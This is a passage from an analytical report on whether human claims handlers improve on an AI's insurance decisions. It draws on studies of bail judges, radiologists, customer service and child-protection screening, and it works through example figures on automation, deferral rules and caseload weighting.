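The formula doesn't account for mistakes that seniors share with the handlers. Seniors often trained the handlers or wrote the guidance. If the guidance is wrong about staining, both will make the same mistake and the override will count as correct. On ambiguous claims, seniors should be able to record that either decision was reasonable, and the insurer can report those overrides separately instead of counting them as right or wrong.

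### Randomly assigning claims to handlers

Random assignment lets the insurer compare handlers by their results instead of by a senior's opinion. Each handler receives about the same mix of claims, so differences in complaints, reopened claims or mistakes found in audits come from the handlers or from luck. The insurer can then check whether handlers who override more often get better results. Hoffman and colleagues tried to do this with hiring managers, whose applicants had not been assigned at random.

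An insurer loses little by assigning claims randomly if its handlers are interchangeable. In the company that *Noise* describes, whoever was available took the next claim, so assignment was already close to random. An insurer that matches claims to specialists, as Lemonade does, would give up some expertise. It could limit the loss by randomising only within a type of claim, so that plumbing claims are assigned randomly among plumbing specialists.

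Auditors would have to check about 1,900 claims from each of two handlers, at a cost of roughly £150,000, to tell a 4% final error rate from a 6% one. Complaints and reopened claims cost nothing extra to count, but a handler who pays every claim will have few of either. Even if error rates were measured perfectly, comparing handlers would show only which ones do better, and the best could still do worse than the AI alone.

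### Randomly withholding the AI's advice

The insurer can also hide the AI's recommendation on a random half of the claims and compare the results to see whether the advice improves handlers' decisions. The system still stores the hidden recommendations, so the insurer also gets independent AI and handler decisions on the same claims. If senior handlers then decide those claims blind, the insurer can compare the AI alone, the handler alone and the handler with advice.

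Handlers may behave differently after working with the AI for a while. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials by whether they randomise individual decisions, decision-makers or groups of decision-makers. Randomising by claim gives the largest sample, but a handler who has learned from the AI to look for staining will also look for it on claims without AI advice, which makes the advice seem less influential than it is. Randomising by handler avoids that problem, but the insurer is then comparing six people with six others, so one unusually good handler can change the result.

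The test can also be slow. To detect a rise in accuracy from 92% to 95%, the insurer needs a reliable answer for about 1,050 claims in each half. Reviewing all 2,100 at £40 each costs £84,000. If the advice is good, customers in the half without it get worse decisions.

A trial of this kind can show that advice changes decisions without showing that it improves them. The admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* measured how much arbitrary modelling choices affected final decisions, not whether those decisions were correct. An insurer that wants to know whether overrides are right also needs data on outcomes.

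### Comparing handlers with the AI at the same payment rate

Suppose one handler pays 70 of 100 claims and five of those payments are wrong. Another handler, with a similar 100 claims, pays 90 and nine are wrong. The first has a lower error rate among paid claims, at 7% against 10%, but that may only be because they refused more claims. To separate good judgment from strictness, the insurer can compare the first handler's payments with the 70 claims the AI rated most likely to be valid. If four of the AI's 70 payments would have been wrong, the handler chose worse than the AI. If five would have been wrong, the handler's overrides did not improve on the AI's choices.

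When a handler denies a claim that the AI would have paid, the insurer may never find out whether the claim was valid, which makes the override hard to check. Economists have solved a very similar problem in research on bail decisions.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, based on facts such as age and previous arrests. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. The researchers call either outcome misconduct. The 2023 working paper has the same main results as the published version but gives more detailed figures. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

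The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Because some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They compared a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This removes disagreement about how many people to release, so a judge's misconduct rate can differ from the algorithm's only if the judge ranked defendants differently.

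Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers got round it because the court assigned judges to shifts on a rotating basis, so that chance largely determined which judge heard a case. For defendants below a given risk score, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They calculated the share of this group that each judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released. Every judge faced a similar group on average.
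2. They plotted the 62 judges on a graph, with the release rate on one axis and the misconduct rate on the other, and fitted a line.
3. They read the line at a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have revealed the whole group's misconduct rate, so this point estimates what would happen if the algorithm released them all.

Repeating this for many risk scores gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every judge's release rate. For all defendants, the estimate was 14.7%. Because many judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk groups, the line usually didn't have to extend far beyond the data. Random assignment was essential, because when the researchers instead assumed the best and worst possible behaviour by every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

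With random assignment, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released defendants at the same rates. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points).

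The results held up when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that the judges were succeeding at some other legitimate goal. The algorithm was a simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when the researchers compared them with a more sophisticated model.

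High- and low-performing judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so override rates would not have identified the better judges. Years of experience and a law degree didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences in performance were not just luck.

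The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked, and used it well. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others put more weight on race. The better judges also set cash bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or addiction treatment. The weaker judges detained more people who had no phone number or lived in another state, which were weak indicators of risk, but were more willing to release people with warning signs that predicted misconduct.

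The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. A claims handler who has just discovered a staged leak might likewise become suspicious of the next few honest customers.

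These explanations are less certain than the main result. The survey was small, and the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably which judges were good. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, but they didn't test whether this training works.

### A claims department with twelve handlers

To use the method in claims, an insurer needs an outcome equivalent to misconduct. For water damage, this could be the repairer's report. Once the insurer pays and someone removes the cabinets, the repairer can often see whether the wall behind them has been rotting for months. If the insurer denies the claim, it may never learn the wall's condition.

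Suppose the insurer randomly assigns 6,000 disputed water claims to 12 handlers over a year, or 500 each. One handler pays 400 of them, and repairers find long-term rot in 48, or 12%. The insurer then looks at the 80% of claims the AI considered most likely to be valid. For each handler, it plots the share of those claims paid against how often repairers found rot in the paid ones, then extends the line to the point where all of them are paid. If the line gives 9% there, the AI would have made 36 wrong payments out of 400, 12 fewer than the handler.

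The same handler must also have wrongly denied 12 more valid claims, because both would have paid 400 claims from the same pool and each invalid claim the handler paid took the place of a valid one. Holding the payment rate fixed therefore shows the harm to customers as well as the cost to the insurer.

Twelve handlers are too few to copy the bail study in full. That study had 62 data points for each line, and one unusual handler could easily tilt a line drawn through 12. With 400 payments, a 12% rate of rot is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, before counting any error in the line. The insurer could not reliably tell which handlers beat the AI, and might only be able to tell whether the department as a whole does much better or worse.

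An insurer can test overrides by paying a random sample of small disputed claims without first deciding whether they are valid. If it pays 1,000 claims under £1,000 this way, repairers can report on all of them. They might find rot in 9% of the 800 claims that the AI ranks highest, give or take two points. If handlers would have denied 200 of the 1,000 and half of those were invalid, the insurer would lose at most £100,000. That may be worthwhile, because a department three points worse than the AI would make about 144 extra wrong payments and 144 extra wrong denials a year. The result might not apply to large claims.

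In another respect, decisions on claims are easier to test than decisions on bail. A detained defendant has no chance to miss court, so no one can observe whether they would have. A denied claim was already valid or invalid when the insurer denied it. While the evidence still exists, the insurer can send a surveyor to a random sample of denied claims to find out which were valid. It needs the statistical method mainly for facts that emerge only after it pays.

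Several of the method's assumptions could fail in a claims department:

- Handlers may swap files, or a manager may give the hardest ones to the best people. The insurer should check that each handler's claims look alike in value, type and AI score.
- Handlers may have goals other than paying valid claims. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A monthly payment target could affect handlers in a similar way.
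- The repairer's report may be unreliable. A repairer who works regularly for the insurer may be too ready to find rot, and one whom the customer chose may be too ready to overlook it.
- Many decisions concern how much to pay. The researchers could treat bail as a choice between release and detention, but a handler who pays for the cabinets and refuses the hall has done neither.
- The AI may change during the year. The insurer would then have to rescore all the claims with one version, although handlers would have been responding to the advice of another.

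## Managing the hard claims left for human handlers

When an insurer automates the easy claims, handlers spend the whole day on hard ones, which changes the figures managers use to judge them. Comparing handlers with one another, or this year's results with last year's, is misleading if the mix of claims has changed.

### How automation changes the workload

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a year. Of these, 7,000 are easy and take a handler 15 minutes each, and 3,000 are hard and take two hours each. Handlers make mistakes on 2% of the easy claims and 12% of the hard ones. The insurer then lets the AI settle all the easy claims.

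| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that handlers decide | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours of work | 7,750 | 6,000 |
| Average time per claim | 47 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Handlers' error rate | 5% | 12% |

Automation has removed 70% of the handlers' claims but only 23% of their hours. Their error rate has risen from 5% last year to 12%, although they decide hard claims as well as before. A manager who compares those two rates might retrain or replace handlers whose work has not got worse. The fair comparison is with last year's error rate on the same kind of claim, so the insurer has to record how hard each claim is before it automates.

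The same confusion can lead an insurer to cut too many staff. If it cuts handlers' hours by 23%, each hard claim still gets two hours. If it cuts their hours by half, each gets 78 minutes. If it cuts them by 70%, to match the fall in claims, each gets 47 minutes, the same as the old average, so a report on time per claim would show no change.

In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) does a similar calculation for the reviews that companies carry out before they buy or release software. Automation saves work only if it saves more time than people spend on exceptions, checks, corrections and maintenance. In the example it saves 1,750 hours, so the saving disappears if handlers spend an extra 35 minutes on each hard claim correcting the AI's mistakes. In a review quoted by Claims Journal, one adjuster says that correcting AI mistakes often takes 15 to 20 minutes. Doing that on all 3,000 hard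 claims would use up about half the saving.

### Hard for the AI or hard for everyone

A claim can be hard for the AI because the file lacks a fact that a handler could obtain, such as a plumber's opinion that the kitchen stain is old and dry. Deferring such a claim to the handler helps a great deal. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that a person with such knowledge could do better than even the best possible model without it.

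An ambiguous claim is still hard after the handler has made the phone calls. The plumber may remember both an old drip and a fresh split, and the policy may not say what happens when a slow leak and a sudden one damage the same floor. Or the owner may have thrown the cabinets away, so nobody can examine them. Canale makes the general point that no reviewer, human or software, can correctly apply a rule that depends on a fact missing from the evidence. Competent handlers will disagree about such a claim, and the one who receives it may get it wrong just as the AI might have.

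Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 hard claims are missing a fact that handlers can obtain, and the other 1,000 are ambiguous. A decision on an ambiguous claim counts as wrong if an ombudsman would overturn it after hearing both sides. The AI would get 30% of each group wrong. Handlers would get 5% of the first group wrong and 26% of the second, or 12% of all 3,000 claims. A two-hour review at £80 an hour costs £160.

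| | Missing fact | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the AI decides | 600 | 300 |
| Errors if a handler decides | 100 | 260 |
| Errors avoided | 500 | 40 |
| Cost of review per error avoided | £640 | £4,000 |

The AI's confidence doesn't show which of these groups a claim belongs to, as with the two claims in the earlier triage example. Reviewing the ambiguous claims costs about six times as much for each error avoided. It can also make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a wrong decision that would count against the AI if it were automatic may pass for careful judgment when it has a handler's name on it.

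The insurer can tell the two groups apart by extending the noise audit from *Noise*. Several handlers independently decide the same deferred claims, first from the file and then again after making any calls they want. If they disagree at first but agree after the calls, the file was missing a fact. If they still disagree, the claim is ambiguous, and more investigation is unlikely to settle it.

### Evidence of strain

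Claims adjusters seem to dislike AI more than any other group of American workers. The job-review site Glassdoor looked at what employees wrote about AI between June 2025 and May 2026. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* reports that 98% of adjusters' reviews mentioning AI were negative, compared with 81% across insurance. The figure for all jobs was 53%, according to Claims Journal.

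These percentages don't show what share of adjusters are unhappy. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* points out that people choose whether to write a review, and that Glassdoor counted a mention of AI as positive if it appeared under "pros" and critical if it appeared under "cons". Fear of losing a job also affects the reviews. A quarter of those that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs, and Glassdoor's economist Chris Martin told WIRED that reviews become more hostile to AI when workers expect layoffs. But people in every occupation choose whether to post, so self-selection alone doesn't easily explain why adjusters are so much more negative than everyone else.

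In WIRED's article *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026), Ahmad Jackson says that after his employer, a large insurer, gave first notices of loss to an AI, adjusters suddenly received many miscategorized claims and had to reroute them. He also found invented details in AI summaries, sometimes only after repeating them to claimants or their lawyers, who blamed him. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who now advises insurers, says a smudge on a lawyer's letter can similarly lead to a wrong payment. Jackson still uses AI for small administrative jobs, such as extending a car rental by a few days. These few accounts can't show how common the errors are, but they show how automated intake can create work that intake statistics don't measure.

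Employment has fallen sharply too. Insurance Business reports that jobs in the "claims adjusting industry" fell by about 21% in the year to May 2026, compared with 2.5% across insurance carriers and related activities. Claims Journal puts the loss at 13,100 jobs, which implies a starting total of about 62,000. But in 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that the number of adjusters would fall by 18,900, or 5%, over ten years, which implies roughly 378,000 adjusters in all. The 21% figure therefore probably describes specialist adjusting firms, and adjusters who work directly for insurers may have fared better or worse. Specialist firms also get more work after natural disasters, so a quiet year could account for some of the drop.

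Advertisements for junior adjusters have fallen by nearly half since early 2024, or since 2025 according to Carrier Management (2026), compared with a 15% fall for entry-level jobs in general. Advertisements for senior adjusters remain about 80% above their 2017 level. This is consistent with insurers automating the easy claims and wanting experienced people for the rest, although Insurance Business notes that cost pressures, changing claim volumes and a general hiring slowdown may also have contributed. Sellers (2026), in *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff*, reports that job openings in finance and insurance more than doubled in a year while hiring barely moved. Employers may be struggling to find the people they want, but the figures cover all jobs in the sector, including those at banks.

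There is some direct evidence of heavier workloads. In a survey reported in Risk & Insurance's *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), 55% of workers' compensation adjusters said they had too many claims, up from 40% a year earlier.

The consultancy Deloitte interviewed the chief claims officers of 17 American property and casualty insurers. They said that 20% of claims staff leave each year on average, and that insurers lose nearly six years of experience with each departure. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, about half of today's handlers will still be there in three years. The officers also said that new hires' productivity had fallen by about 15%, and insurers that relied more on underprepared staff reported paying up to 20% more on claims. These figures are executives' estimates, and Deloitte sells advice on the problem. The 20% increase in payments is also the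 largest reported, and the higher payments weren't necessarily mistakes.

Customers haven't obviously suffered. Insurance Business cites a 2026 survey by the research firm JD Power, which found that satisfaction with American property claims rose and that repairs and final payments came faster. But easy claims can dominate averages like these. If 7,000 customers get their money in seconds and 3,000 wait longer than before, average satisfaction could still rise.

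### Has anyone measured the change in difficulty?

No published study appears to have measured how hard handlers' claims were before and after an insurer automated the easy ones. The nearest evidence comes from customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 647 workers at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. For 17 days in August 2024, an AI agent answered standard enquiries for about half the workers, who supervised it, took over when it failed, and handled all non-standard enquiries themselves. The other workers handled both kinds of enquiry themselves.

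In the Taobao experiment, workers with the AI gave more attention to the non-standard chats, switching away from them less often and for shorter periods. This supports the claim that automation frees people to concentrate on hard cases. However, the AI handled less than 10% of chats, and nobody used the time saved to cut staff during the experiment. In the claims example, an insurer that kept all its handlers would have 155 minutes for each hard claim, and one that halved their number would have 78. The Taobao result is relevant to the insurer that kept its handlers but provides little evidence about the one that halved them.

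Customers also gave much lower ratings to the chats that the AI handled. Workers rescued these chats fairly well when the AI couldn't solve a technical problem. They did worse when the software called them in because the customer was already frustrated, and they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in those chats. Workers who chose to step in earlier did better. Nobody randomised the timing, so the angriest customers may simply have been the hardest to help. Still, an insurer could reasonably have its chatbot pass a claim to a human handler as soon as the cause is in dispute, before the customer becomes frustrated.

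The effect may also depend on skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which an AI chatbot filtered out people who weren't interested. Low-skilled agents then took longer per customer because the ones left were harder. (A child-protection experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), also examines complex cases, but its algorithm advised workers and did not take the simple cases away.)

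An insurer could fill the gap itself by saving a random sample of a few hundred claims that handlers decided before it automates. A year later, it could mix these with a sample of the claims handlers now decide, hide the dates, and ask senior handlers to rate how hard each claim is and whether the decision was right. The insurer could then distinguish changes in the difficulty of the claims from changes in the quality of handlers' decisions.

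### Losing practice

Besides appearing to perform worse, handlers may eventually lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator now gets less practice. Automation can also look safe for years while the operators are people who learned the job by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

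Unlike control-room operators, claims handlers still make decisions all day, so a senior handler who stops seeing simple leak claims will probably stay quite good at disputed ones. The danger is greater for trainees. In Claims Journal's *The Adjuster's Year Ahead*, Rami Hashish, an injury expert who runs the company Silent Witness, writes that ten years ago a first-year adjuster would close 40 simple car-injury claims before touching a complex one, and so learned what a normal claim looks like. Today, he writes, those files never reach the trainee, whose first real claim may be a hard one.

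Easy claims also give clearer feedback. If a trainee misreads a receipt, a colleague can show them the mistake that afternoon. If they misjudge a stained floor, they may never find out, because the claim might have no agreed answer. A trainee who starts with ambiguous claims could work for years without learning much.

There is little direct evidence that handlers are losing skill. Hashish is giving an opinion, and Deloitte's 15% fall in new hires' productivity could result from harder claims, worse training or both. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise an AI may lose their skills over time, but their 17-day study was too short to test this. Even so, the training problem seems serious enough to act on before there is better evidence, because an insurer can't quickly produce a handler with ten years' experience. Reyes (2026), who runs claims at the insurer Openly, says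 that training has not kept up with the judgment adjusters now need. Deloitte's interviews suggest this is because most of the $8,000 to $10,000 that insurers spend on a new adjuster's first year goes on rules, systems and procedures.

### Backlogs, fatigue and long runs of similar claims

The routing rule in the earlier sections assumes that a handler's error rate is fixed and that a review is available whenever the AI refers a claim. Research from 2026 relaxes both assumptions.

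Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that passes cases to experts who can fall behind. The cost of deferring a case then includes the review and the extra waiting that one more case causes. The best policy compares this total with the expected cost of a wrong AI answer, so the AI should decide more cases alone as the queue grows. If w is the cost of the wait, the routing rule becomes:

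p < h + (c + w)/L

Suppose each day's wait costs a customer £10 and handlers clear 20 claims a day. With 20 claims already in the queue, a new one waits a day and w is £10. With 400, it waits 20 days and w is £200. If a review costs £40, a mistake costs £1,000 and handlers get 4% wrong, the AI should settle a claim alone when its error probability is below 9% with the short queue and 28% with the long one. (Each new claim may also delay later ones, which would raise both limits.)

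The limit should move much less for proposed denials. With the earlier costs of £10,000 for a wrongful denial and £1,000 for a wrongful payment, it rises only from about 0.9% to 2.9%. When the queue is long, the insurer should let the AI pay more claims but still send nearly all proposed denials to a person. A backlog that lasts for months is a reason to hire more handlers, but the rule treats their number as fixed. An insurer that halved its staff could therefore use the resulting queue to justify more automation.

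Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the right answer, which is equivalent to setting h to zero. The assumption is roughly true for some claims with a missing fact but clearly false for ambiguous ones. Their rule would therefore send handlers too many ambiguous claims, which would delay the claims that a phone call could settle.

Handlers' accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system learns when a person tends to do badly and gives them fewer cases at those times. On an image-sorting task, it raised the combined accuracy of person and AI from 90.4% to 93.7% for the reviewer whose accuracy dropped most, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the steadiest of the three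 tested. The reviewers were mostly simulated, but replaying the same people's real answers gave similar gains.

An insurer couldn't track a handler's accuracy as closely, since it may take months to learn whether a decision was right. But most of the gain in the experiment came from the usual pattern of accuracy over time. The system lost at most 0.36 percentage points when it had no information about the person's recent mistakes. An insurer could therefore use past audits to find out when its handlers do best. If a handler is tired, the insurer could hold a disputed leak claim until the next morning rather than return it to the AI, which can't phone the plumber. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of people's accuracy to monitor them, and recommend using the records only to decide who gets which case.

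Even a rested reviewer can make mistakes after seeing too many similar cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral systems tend to pass rare types of case to human reviewers. In one set of chest X-rays with few examples of a collapsed lung, the systems deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung images when they deferred 10% of all images.

The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but 62% of them when 90% were. Likewise, they were less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when most images were non-smooth. Accuracy didn't decline during the session, so tiredness was probably not the cause. People seem to have expected a more even mix, and after a long run of identical answers they were more likely to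 wrongly switch to the other one.

A handler who has denied eight stained-floor claims in a row might likewise feel that the ninth should be valid. The participants were not experts, though, and nobody told them how common each type was, whereas experienced handlers may know what to expect. Research on airport screening has found a different problem, that people miss dangerous objects because they are rare. An insurer can't assume that either effect occurs in its own department, but it can check whether handlers' error rates change after long runs of the same decision.

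### Weighted caseloads

An insurer that judges handlers by how many files they close will penalise them for taking hard ones. Suppose a handler has 30 hours a week for deciding claims. Before automation, that was enough for about 39 claims of the usual mix. After automation, it is enough for 15 hard claims, so the handler's output appears to fall by more than 60%. A handler who keeps to the old target of 39 can spend only 46 minutes on each claim instead of two hours.

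The insurer can solve this by weighting claims by the time they need. If an easy claim counts as one point and a hard one as eight, the handler's weekly capacity is 120 points under either mix. The insurer should set the weights by timing careful reviews, because past averages may reflect years of rushing. It also needs to update them, because if disputed leaks start to take three hours and still earn eight points, handlers will have a reason to rush or avoid those claims.

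The same weights help the insurer set staff numbers. The 3,000 hard claims total 24,000 points, or 6,000 hours, excluding time for audits, training and correcting the AI's summaries.

### Second opinions

When a claim file is missing a fact, a second handler who reads the same file can't supply it, so the insurer gets more from a phone call or a site visit. Second opinions are more useful for ambiguous claims. If three handlers decide each claim independently, each with a 26% chance of error, the majority will be wrong about 17% of the time.

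The insurer needs the third handler only when the first two disagree, which would happen on about 38% of claims. For 1,000 ambiguous claims, the extra opinions would cost about £222,000 and prevent about 92 errors, which is about £2,400 per error. That is reasonable for avoiding a £10,000 wrongful denial but too much for avoiding a £1,000 wrongful payment.

Real handlers would gain less than this, because they make some of the same mistakes. The second handler should therefore decide without seeing the first handler's decision and, if possible, have different experience, like the former plumber in an earlier example.

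### Mixed queues

Sending handlers a few easy claims takes little of their time. A random 350 of the 7,000 would take about 88 hours a year. Four trainees could each decide nearly 90, more than twice the 40 that Hashish remembers. They would decide each claim before seeing the AI's answer, and if they disagreed with it, an experienced handler would review the claim before the insurer paid or denied it. These disagreements would also add to the insurer's random audits of automatic settlements.

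Such a small number of easy claims won't do much to break up long runs of hard ones, so the insurer can alternate leaks with storm damage and theft. It doesn't yet know which claims are valid, so it can't balance valid and invalid ones, but it can tell handlers that the mix may be uneven, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest. A note that about 80% of recent stained-floor claims turned out to be seepage might stop a handler from second-guessing the ninth denial in a row. It might also lead handlers to deny claims without examining them, so the insurer should test the note on some handlers first.

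### Rules for settling doubt

More reviews won't resolve a claim if the insurer has never said what to do when the cause remains uncertain. The insurer can write a rule for such claims. At the costs used earlier, denying a claim makes sense only if the handler is at least 91% sure it is invalid. A simple rule for water damage might read: "If a plumber reports a sudden failure and no document shows an earlier leak, pay claims under £5,000." Courts in Britain and the United States already use similar defaults, and generally interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer that wrote it.

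A rule that lets handlers settle the 1,000 ambiguous claims in 30 minutes each instead of two hours would also save 1,500 hours, almost as much as automating the 7,000 easy claims did. Handlers also treat customers more equally under a rule, because the decision on a given stain no longer depends on who picks up the file.

Once the rule exists, software may be able to apply it. Canale tested this on 300 invented company projects with written policies and neatly organised facts. An ordinary rule-based program passed all 1,700 reviews, while the best of three language models passed 95%. But the program worked because people had already written the rules and supplied the facts. In a water claim, a handler may still have to phone the plumber to get the facts needed to apply the rule.

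The insurer will pay some invalid claims this way, and a few customers may learn what the plumber's report needs to contain. A limit on the amount and random checks on the plumbers would reduce that risk. Handlers should be free to depart from the rule when they can point to evidence it doesn't cover. To test the rule, the insurer can give 12 handlers the same 20 ambiguous claims before and after introducing it. If the handlers are still divided afterwards, its wording is probably ambiguous.

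## Evidence on whether human review improves decisions

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether insurers decide claims better when handlers can override an AI. In *InsClaimBench*, claims experts were more accurate than the AI models, but the experts worked alone on invented files. The nearest evidence from working professionals comes from child protection, courts, radiology and banking.

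Most of these studies randomise whether the person making the decision sees the AI's advice, which shows whether the AI helps the person. But an insurer that already uses AI needs to know whether the person improves on the AI. That requires an estimate of what the AI would have done alone, and researchers can rarely let software decide serious cases unsupervised.

In these studies, people contributed facts the AI lacked, corrected for some faulty inputs, pursued goals a score leaves out, and made customers more willing to accept advice. They also made changes that were no better than chance and misjudged how much the AI's answer added to what they already knew.

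### Facts the score didn't have

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, February 2026 version) describes a 17-month trial in which these teams could see a risk score only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

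The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. It summarised the family's past contact with the authorities, most of which workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new report. Workers could ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

The researchers measured harm from hospital records, so the results don't depend on the agency's opinion of its decisions. When teams had access to the score, later injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, and the corresponding figure for chance was about 5%.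 For scale, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than the others. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not this way of combining them, so the evidence is good but not conclusive. When a temporary fault hid the score from teams who should have had it, the children did no better than those in the comparison group, which supports the result.

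Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. The share of investigated children on whom investigators found an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. The teams' notes also referred more often to who had custody and to what had changed since earlier reports. This is probably because the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could think harder about how the new report fitted with it.

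Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations for children whose case notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", which was about half the cases, and hardly changed for the others. The same pattern appeared for reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit.

The work on the kitchen claim could be divided in a similar way, with the AI summarising the owner's policy and past claims while the handler concentrates on whether the plumber's account explains the stain. But the trial's main result is that people made better decisions with a score, which isn't direct evidence that they did better than the score would have alone.

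### What the score would have done alone

The county could not let the score decide by itself, because state law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the family's history. For the children whose teams had no score, Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. This divides the children into four groups.

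| Team without the score | Score alone | How the researchers get the child's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Would investigate | Use the hospital record |
| Did not investigate | Would not investigate | Use the hospital record |
| Investigated | Would not investigate | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Did not investigate | Would investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the recorded harm |

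The assumption in the third row favours the score, because it treats skipping an investigation as harmless to the child. For the fourth row, nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a range of values. They set the minimum harm at the level of someone with no relevant hospital visits. More than half of the children in the trial had no hospital visit after the report, so even a large assumed benefit could not reduce their harm any further.

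On this estimate, teams with the score did better than the score alone unless an investigation reduces harm by more than one standard deviation. An effect that large seems unlikely, because it would be about twice the gap between foster children and other children. People probably added something, since the assumptions favour the score, but the difference between the two results is not statistically significant, so they may have added nothing.

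The comparison also covers only one score. The researchers calculated that if investigations are very effective, an ideal rule that investigated exactly the children who would later suffer the most harm would do better than the teams. In that case, a better algorithm might too.

A second check tested whether the agency should have required teams to investigate more of the children with the top score of 20. Among the top-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had it. The teams had already found most of the children at risk, so a compulsory rule would have added little. An insurer could run the same check by auditing claims where handlers overrode high-confidence AI recommendations. If those claims went wrong no more often than others, the insurer would have little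 reason to forbid the overrides.

### Correcting for bad inputs

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence on how people respond to wrong scores. The county uses a similar 1-to-20 score to help hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. If the predicted risk of foster care is 18 or higher, the screen shows that an investigation is mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high.

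De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers overrode 34% of all flags for mandatory investigation and 43% of those shown by mistake. The difference is real but not large, and workers still followed most of the mistaken flags.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Over half of the investigations in the first group led the agency to open a case for the family, compared with 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

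Workers took the score into account, although reading the records and ignoring the score would have produced much the same pattern. Among reports whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Workers seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several. The study is retrospective, and the fault may have affected some kinds of family more than others, so the exact percentages could partly reflect which cases had wrong scores.

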